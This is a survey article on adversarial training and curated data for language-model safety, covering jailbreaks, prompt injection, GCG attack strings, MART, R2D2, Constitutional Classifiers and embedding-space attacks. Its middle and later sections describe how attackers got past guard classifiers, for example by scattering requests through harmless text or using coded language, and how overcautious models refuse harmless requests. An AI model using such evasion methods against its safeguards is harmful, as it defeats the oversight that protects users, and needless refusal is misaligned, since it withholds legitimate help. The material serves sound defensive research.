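# Adversarial training and curated datasets for safer, more reliable language models

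## What adversarial training and data curation change in a model

Adversarial training and data curation are two ways to make a language model safer or more accurate by changing what it learns from. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make the model fail, pair each one with the behaviour the model should have shown, and train on the pairs. They usually repeat the search as the model improves. In data curation, they select, write, filter or label training data for a stated purpose, such as keeping out weapon-making instructions or adding answers that politely decline dangerous requests. Both methods change the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, whereas the filters that companies often put around a finished model block dangerous questions and answers without changing the weights.

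### How text prediction leads to bad answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of many small predictions:

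$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's earlier tokens. In pretraining, the first training stage, developers adjust $\theta$ until the model gives high probability to the text in a very large corpus. This trains the model to produce text that resembles the corpus. Whether a sentence is true or decent affects this training only through how often the sentence appears.

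When a user asks a freshly pretrained model how to build a bomb, instructions are a likely continuation if the corpus contains pages where they follow such a question, and nothing in the training has made them less likely. Later safety training may teach the model to refuse, but it leaves much of this material in the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the model falls back on its pretraining data and answers when that later training fails to cover a query.

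A skew in the training data can make a model's output completely one-sided. Suppose that 70% of the sentences in a corpus that begin "The nurse took off" continue with "her coat" and 30% with "his coat". Given that prompt, a model that fits the corpus well assigns "her" a probability of 0.7. A program that always picks the most likely token will then write "her" every time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a confident false answer. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn what a sentence about a birthday looks like without being able to work out the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even when the corpus contains none.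 They show that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at an easier task, sorting plausible sentences into valid and invalid ones. That error rate is high for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model could escape this result by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict the corpus very poorly, and pretraining optimises prediction. The result also has limits that matter when choosing training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version, found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent facts that recur in the corpus or to fail at systematic matters such as arithmetic, so those errors have some other cause.

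### The training stages, and where each method enters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers collect and clean raw data before any training. They filter out harmful content and duplicates, try to improve the balance of topics and sources, and sometimes remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. This is the only stage at which they can keep dangerous material, such as bomb instructions, from ever reaching the model. Pretraining then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so repeating it with a different filter is expensive.

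The result is a base model, which continues text but has not learned to behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning does that, with far less data. It comes in several forms, and developers usually combine them:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example prompts with example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now only in answers that somebody chose.
- Preference training uses comparisons. People, or another model, see two answers to one prompt and mark the better, and training makes answers of that kind more probable.
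- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a score follows, and the update raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The score can come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from a check on the result, as when a maths answer is right or wrong.

Developers curate fine-tuning data by choosing which examples to include. They can pair a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal, include as many male nurses as female ones, and give "I don't know" as the answer to a question about an obscure person's birthday. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a model tuned to do well on them learns to guess.

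Adversarial training also happens mostly during fine-tuning. Searching for failures requires a model that already has the behavior being tested, such as refusing the plainly worded bomb request. The search also has to be repeated as the weights change, because an input that causes a failure now may not cause one after further training. This is more practical in fine-tuning, where a few thousand more updates take little compute compared with a new pretraining run.

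### Where adversarial training came from

The method is older than today's language models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make the network choose a different class, and found one for every sample they tried. The altered pictures, which they called adversarial examples, looked the same as the originals to a person, yet a well-known network labelled a whole series of them "ostrich". Random noise had much less effect. Digits so noisy that people could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, while far smaller, deliberately chosen changes brought accuracy to zero. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different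 pictures.

The same paper describes the first attempt at a remedy. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. A small network's test error on handwritten digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a standard safeguard against overfitting. The test used ordinary digits, so the result did not show that the network could resist attack, and searching for each adversarial example took too much computation for wide use.

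In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed how to find adversarial examples with less computation. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. A linear unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so if every pixel changes slightly in the direction that increases the sum, thousands of tiny effects add up to a large one. The best direction for every pixel can be found by calculating the gradient once, which gives the rate at which the network's error changes as each pixel changes. In an example reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), one step along the sign of that gradient makes the network classify an image of a panda as a gibbon.

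When adversarial examples supplied half the training signal, a digit classifier's error on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained two control networks on inputs with random noise of the same size. Their error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, which is good evidence that the improvement came from searching for damaging inputs rather than from adding variety. The 17.9% figure is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

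Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed how much that matters. Networks that they trained on one-step examples with larger changes had no resistance at all to an attack that took several steps. They proposed to fix in advance the whole class of attacks that a network should withstand, and to train against the worst member of that class:

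$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change to the pixels. The attacker may choose any change in the set $\mathcal{S}$, for instance any that alters no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The loss, $\ell_\theta$, rises as the network with weights $\theta$ does worse on the altered picture. The inner $\max$ is the highest loss that a permitted change can cause. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over pictures and labels drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer $\min$ means choosing the weights that minimize this average.

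Training alternates between the two parts. An inner loop starts from a random point near the picture and takes several gradient steps that increase the loss, returning to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. An outer loop then updates the weights as if the altered picture were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update is valid for smooth functions and exact maxima, even though changing the weights also changes which $\delta$ is worst. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

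On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the resulting network classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Later networks have narrowed both gaps but not closed them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. The most robust on CIFAR-10 scores 93.6% on unaltered pictures, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, and 75.28% under a standard battery of four attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. So even on this small, exactly defined problem, the most robust network mislabels about one attacked picture in four.

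### What changes when the model writes text

An image classifier is robust if small changes to its input don't change the label it assigns. This requirement makes sense because a panda with altered pixels is still a panda. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) instead require that a language model under attack produce no harmful content, whatever the prompt. The prompt that triggers such content need not resemble any prompt from training.

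Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the matching objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})} \left[ h(x,y) \right] \right]$$

Now $x$ is a harmful request and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains every prompt $\tilde{x}$ that an attacker could make from it while keeping its intent. The model $\pi_\theta$ may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the formula averages over its possible answers $y$. The formula uses a judgement about harm instead of a correct label, so $h(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer helps with the harmful request and 0 if it does not.

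The classifier's formula includes "no change" among the permitted changes, so training also penalises errors on clean pictures. In the language-model version, $\mathcal{D}$ holds only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Developers therefore have to protect usefulness separately. Both Hu and colleagues and Akhondzadeh and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts drifts from what it was before.

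Researchers disagree about whether language models are harder to defend against attacks than image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think they are, because "harmful" has no formal definition and the set of possible attacks has no natural boundary. They also report the opposing view that a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier's right answer depends on the input, since it must say "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. This makes the language model's goal simpler to state, but it helps less with checking whether the model meets that goal, because an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that are each harmless, so that the model shouldn't have withheld any single answer.

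Adversarial training is also harder for text because text is discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be swapped for another token, so the gradient gives only a hint about which substitution to try, and the program must test candidates by running the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens can take $10^{100}$ forms. Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient steps per picture during CIFAR-10 training. Text requires so much more computation that some methods perturb the numbers inside the model instead of the words. Weak search also distorts evaluation, since a model may survive an automatic attack only because the attack is weak. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that automatic attacks could generally break any undefended image classifier completely, while those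 on language models did worse than human attackers.

The second difficulty is that a language model generates its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it, whereas a classifier produces a label in one calculation. The usual outer loop trains the model to give a fixed refusal to each attacked prompt, so the model learns what to write after "I can't" but gets no direct training on what to write after "Sure". Akhondzadeh and colleagues state formally that the probability of refusing at the start can be close to 1 while the probability of switching to a refusal after a compliant opening stays low.

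### Attacks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to withhold. For example, a model might refuse a request for bomb-making instructions but answer when the user presents the request as material for a chemistry lesson. *Jailbroken* (2023) traces such failures to two causes. The first is competition between objectives. The same training penalizes both harmful answers and refusals of harmless instructions, and a prompt can exploit the conflict between them. The second is a mismatch in breadth. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses this account and describes safety training as prone to overfitting to the patterns it covers.

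In a prompt injection, the dangerous text comes from a third party. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, one email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the assistant obeys. The user did nothing wrong, and forwarding mail can be appropriate, but the model failed by following an instruction that came from the email rather than the user.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack gets the harmful result. It means little without the number of attempts. If an attack works on each request 12% of the time, a test with one try per request will give a rate of about 12%. If the attacker gets ten independent tries and a request counts as broken when any of them succeeds, the rate for the same model is about 72%.

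Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process and gets a warning about violence. Researchers measure it as the share of harmless requests of this kind that the model refuses. They need to report this figure alongside the attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

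Measuring how often attacks succeed requires deciding which answers count as harmful. Early tests looked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they could score a friendly but empty reply as a successful attack. Most researchers now use a judge model, which is a language model that takes the request and the answer and returns a verdict or a score. In the training procedure of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, for instance, an answer counts as harmful when the judge scores it above 0.5. Judges make mistakes and attackers can fool them, so a reported success rate depends partly on which judge was used.

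## Collecting prompts that make a model fail and retraining on them

In the simplest form of adversarial training for a language model, people write the attacks, label the failures and supply the right answers by hand before each round of retraining.

Suppose a model refuses to tell a user how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. A tester then asks for a scene in which a burglar teaches an apprentice to do it, and the model writes one that includes a working method. A labeller marks the answer as harmful, a writer revises the scene to leave out the method, and the developers train the model on the prompt and the revised answer. In the second round, the model writes a harmless burglar scene, but it gives the method when the tester poses the request as an exam question for trainee locksmiths. The labeller marks this answer as harmful too, the writer supplies a better one, and the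 developers add the new pair to the training set alongside the first.

The second failure shows how little a model may learn from one pair. The developers wanted it to learn to withhold the method, but the burglar scene could equally have taught it to be careful in fiction or to avoid burglars altogether, in which case it will start refusing people who write crime novels. More rounds and harmless requests paired with helpful answers both help to rule out these misinterpretations.

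A human tester is also a rough substitute for the inner loop, which is meant to find the worst prompt an attacker could write, because a tester usually stops at the first one that works. Retraining can only correct the kinds of failure that somebody found, so how well it works depends a lot on who attacks the model and how hard they try.

### Human attackers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) applied this loop to a classifier that flags offensive messages in conversations. People tried to write offensive messages that it would label safe, and the researchers retrained it on the successful ones, then repeated the process. These messages contained less profanity than existing datasets because classifiers could already detect swear words. They were offensive through figures of speech, negation, or remarks that make sense only to a reader with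 some knowledge of the world. Classifiers trained on them were harder to fool. The researchers left for future work the question of whether the same approach would make models that generate text safe.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, studied models that write text and published 38,961 attacks on them. They compared four kinds of model at three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were harder to break at larger sizes. The other three kinds, which included a plain language model and one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, showed no such trend.

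### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set a stricter goal in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They had in mind future systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic, so a low average error rate isn't enough. They chose a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe and tried to eliminate it.

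The task was to continue a story without describing an injury to any character. A generator fine-tuned on fan fiction took three sentences as input and produced a fourth. A much smaller classifier, with 304 million parameters, scored how likely the new sentence was to describe an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. Failing to discard an injurious sentence counted as a catastrophe. The first classifier was trained on 166,210 story snippets, and contractors had labelled about 10% of them as injurious.

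The researchers then attacked the classifier in three ways, adding the results to the training data each time. In the first attack, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. This gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier let through. This gave another 12,514 examples, but labellers found an injury in only 21% of them.

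In the third attack, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractors produced 4,904 training examples with it. Each time the researchers added adversarial snippets, they removed the same number of ordinary ones, so that a later classifier could not do better merely because it had seen more data.

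Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, they needed 13 minutes for the original and 26 for the final one. Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, and the tool roughly cancelled that gain. The 44-minute average is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Most snippets that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, which suggests that they exploited existing weaknesses rather than new ones introduced by the retraining.

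Ziegler and colleagues tested how the training affected performance on ordinary text, using 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these and rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets (25.5% before adversarial training and 24.5% after). The training therefore had no visible effect on performance here, but every classifier missed only two or three injuries, too few for the test to detect a small change in either direction.

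Readers judged the filtered generator's output to be about as good as the unfiltered generator's, even though the filter throws away a quarter of harmless text. A story has many acceptable next sentences, so if the filter rejects one, the generator can propose another. This allowed the researchers to discard anything that scored above roughly 0.2%. A chatbot that has to answer a particular question about medicines has far fewer acceptable answers, and Ziegler and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether such strict thresholds would work for open-ended text in general.

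In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), Ziegler, writing under his username, conceded that the team had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious sentence. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. Some remaining failures were blatant. In about 40 minutes, one researcher used the tool to construct a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. Ziegler also said the tone of the team's original announcement had been too positive.

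He offered several explanations. The contractors were told to get the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that somebody had died the day before. The classifier rarely trained on blatant injuries that it had missed. The team also updated it only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could keep reusing a trick that had worked. The classifier may also have been too small to learn from the examples. With the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, it let through more than 99% of the tool-made snippets held out for validation.

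Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of the attack examples, such as odd word choices left by the tool, and becoming stricter only on text that had them. That would explain why it was harder for the contractors to fool but did no better on random text. He did not consider the project proof that adversarial training fails, because different training choices might have given a different result.

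### Attacks written by another model

Having people write attack prompts is slow and expensive. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) cites the example of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, for which more than 350 people wrote 14 batches of prompts over several months.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a second language model to write the attacks. They tried prompting it with and without examples, and training it by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning. But Ziegler and colleagues tried to fine-tune an attacking model for their injury task and failed. Ge and colleagues object that earlier work concentrated on finding failures and rarely went on to fix the model.

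MART, short for multi-round automatic red-teaming, closes the loop. Ge and colleagues started from LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and used the result as the starting point for both an attacker and a target. They also wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand and kept roughly 700 of them for testing. The attacker first learned to take a harmful prompt and write a similar one. Each round then had four steps:

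1. The attacker reads the prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes new ones like them.
2. The target answers.
3. Two reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings, score every answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker. Answers that score well on both scales become training data for the target, together with their prompts.

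The helpfulness score is meant to prevent blanket refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a tweet based on an insulting stereotype about San Francisco. The target replies that the stereotype is false and that it cannot help. This answer scores 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it is left out of the training set. Another user asks what people who want to skip taxes would ask an accountant. The target warns that this is illegal and lists questions about legal ways to save. This answer scores 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it is added to the training set.

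Under this selection rule, if the target gives only one answer to a prompt and that answer is unsafe, it has no good answer to learn from. The prompts that most need fixing therefore contribute nothing directly to its training in that round. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this in the first and last rounds. In the first, they added answers that the target wrote with a safety reminder in front of the prompt. In the last, they sampled several answers per prompt and kept a good one if there was any.

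The table shows the violation rate, which is the percentage of answers that the safety reward model scored below 0.5.

| Test prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts kept for testing | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Harmful prompts from an Anthropic dataset | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

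About 60% of the improvement on the handwritten prompts came in the first round, before the attacker had learned anything from the target's mistakes. The attacker got slightly ahead of the target in the second round but fell behind in later rounds. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because so few attacks succeeded that new training data had become scarce.

The 85% reduction in violations in the first row of the table is based on scores from the same reward model that chose the training data. When people judged the answers to the same prompts, the violation rate fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of slightly more than half. The human raters found fewer violations in ChatGPT (5.7%) and Llama 2-Chat (4.2%). Helpfulness scores on the researchers' own ordinary prompts fell by 3 to 4% between the first and fourth rounds.

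These results come from a 2023 model with little safety training, and the attacks were single messages. *MTSA* (2025) extends multi-round red teaming to conversations with several turns and uses MART as a baseline.

### R2D2 and its pool of attack strings

Ge and colleagues also tested MART's target model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automatic search that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps altering it to raise the probability that the model starts to comply. The strings usually look like gibberish. They drew the most harmful answers of any attack in the first round, but were much less effective once the target had trained on some of them. Ge and colleagues point out that GCG strings always come at the end of a request and read strangely, so a model can easily learn to spot them. Training on them gave only mediocre gains on prompts in normal language.

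Strings optimised against an old version of a model are therefore poor training data for the current one. The search could be repeated after every weight update, but this would be slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that finding one string takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), avoids starting over by keeping a pool of 180 strings and improving them during training. For each model update, R2D2 draws eight strings from the pool, runs five steps of GCG on each against the current weights, and trains the model to withstand the improved strings, which then return to the pool. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool at random to keep the attacks varied.

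The model's weights change to reduce the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $x$ is the request with its attack string, $t$ is the compliant text the attack is meant to elicit, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. The first term grows as the model becomes more likely to produce $t$, so it pushes the model away from compliance. The second term trains it to give the refusal. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on ordinary conversations, which the researchers included to keep the model useful.

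Training for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours. Building eight new strings for every update, at 20 minutes per string, would have taken over 1,300 chip-hours.

GCG succeeded in 5.9% of test cases against the R2D2 model, which was trained from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. It succeeded in 31.8% and 30.2% of cases against the two smaller Llama 2 chat models, which were among the most robust open models of the time. R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack tested compared with Zephyr, a version of Mistral given ordinary fine-tuning with the same codebase. The gains were smaller against attacks that differed most from GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which a language model rewrites the request until it works. Averaged over all attacks, both Llama models were still more robust than R2D2. Training against one strong attack mainly protected the model from that attack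 and similar ones, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several different kinds.

R2D2 also seems to have made the model somewhat less helpful. On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, the trained model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The two models also had different fine-tuning data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. MT-Bench also doesn't measure over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect from repeatedly training a model to produce the same refusal.

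Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench, the test suite behind these figures, because earlier papers had used at least nine incompatible ways of measuring attacks. Changing the number of tokens that a model writes before a judge evaluates its answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes that number at 512. The suite contains 510 harmful behaviours. In its first large comparison, of 18 attack methods and 33 models, every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. Size made no difference to robustness within a model family, although Ganguli and colleagues had found that it did in models trained on human feedback. Differences between families were large, which suggests that training data and methods cause them.

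### Guard classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

MART and R2D2 retrain the model that answers the user. Developers can instead run the loop on a separate classifier that checks the conversation, much as Ziegler and colleagues did with their story filter. The classifier protects the system as a whole but leaves the answering model unchanged, so anyone who can run that model without the classifier gets all of that model's original weaknesses.

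Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built guards of this kind at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need correct help at many steps, so a trick that works on only one question is much less useful to them.

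The training data starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which might permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions across these categories, along with harmless and harmful answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and a model given descriptions of such jailbreaks generates new ones. Sharma and colleagues then fine-tune two classifiers on this material plus a large set of harmless text. One checks the user's message, while the other checks the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off when the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold.

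About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with up to $15,000 on offer for a jailbreak. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have deployed it.

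The results that make the method look practical come from a second system, which used smaller classifiers and a constitution covering only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks, including kinds kept out of the training data, from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase on chemistry questions, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The human attackers never tested this system. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

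*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to this pair of classifiers. Further testing had shown that attackers could get past the pair by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

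The first change was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust than the old pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute. The next version added a lighter classifier in front, which screened all traffic and passed on only the tenth that looked suspicious. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. It takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using learned weights. The model already computes these numbers as it writes, so the probe adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

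| System | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then full classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then full classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious failure here means an attack that got more than five of eight test questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The final design clearly takes much less compute to run than the old pair. The drop in refusals is smaller than the paper's introduction suggests, which compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. In a like-for-like comparison, the old pair's rate was 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

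The robustness figures are based on very few failures. The old pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the final system had one in 198,000. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four, so having only one could partly be luck. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody found one for the version with two classifiers in sequence during its bounty programme either, but expert attackers working outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

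## Attacking the model's internal numbers during training

R2D2 spends nearly all its computing time searching for attack strings. Each of its five search steps tests about 500 candidate strings, so improving one string takes 2,565 runs of the model. The weight update that follows takes one more run.

Several later methods avoid this search by attacking the numbers a model converts words into. A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers it looks up in a table. Like pixel values, these numbers can change by tiny amounts, so one gradient calculation is enough to shift them all slightly in a direction that makes a harmful answer more likely. The altered numbers don't have to match a token, so the attack has no candidates to test.

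That freedom is also the method's weakness, because users can't type an altered embedding that matches no token. Training on such attacks is useful only if the model's resistance carries over to attacks made of real words.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested whether it does. Their method, CAT, starts from a harmful request, a harmful answer that the attack should draw out, and a fixed one-line refusal. Training then repeats three steps:

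1. The attack takes ten gradient steps that raise the probability of the harmful answer. It keeps each embedding close to its original value, within 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model.
2. With the altered embeddings in place, the training program updates the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
3. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations with helpful answers and no attack, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

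The second step lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$$

Here $x$ is the request's embeddings, $\delta$ is the change the attack makes to them, $\hat{y}$ is the harmful answer and $y$ is the refusal. Suppose that under attack the harmful answer has a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.3. The loss is $\log 0.6 - \log 0.3 = 0.69$. If the update changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.9, the loss falls to $-2.89$. Whole answers usually have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratio between the two.

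This loss has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 would lower the loss by another 4.6, even though the model was already refusing most of the time. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs to keep training from pushing either term too far. R2D2's penalty on the harmful answer, $-\log(1-p)$, has a lower limit of zero, but when the team tried it with embedding attacks, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

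They trained five small models and attacked each with 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN generates readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The last column covers 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", phrased as commands like those in HarmBench.

| Model | GCG success, before → after (%) | AutoDAN success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
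|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 75 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |

Models trained to resist altered embeddings also became more resistant to GCG and AutoDAN. Some became more resistant to PAIR as well, but Phi-3-mini and Mistral barely improved. The training also made the models worse at ordinary conversation, lowering their MT-Bench scores by between 0.2 and 1.8 points out of ten.

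The same tests showed that R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, a fault MT-Bench had missed. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked "Could you please", and rephrasing swayed it just as easily when the request was for a bomb. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to phrasing in their own models, though those refused far fewer harmless requests. CAT also did better than R2D2 against PAIR. On Zephyr, PAIR's success rate was 60% for R2D2 and 0% for CAT according to the paper's chart, but 40% and 10% according to its text.

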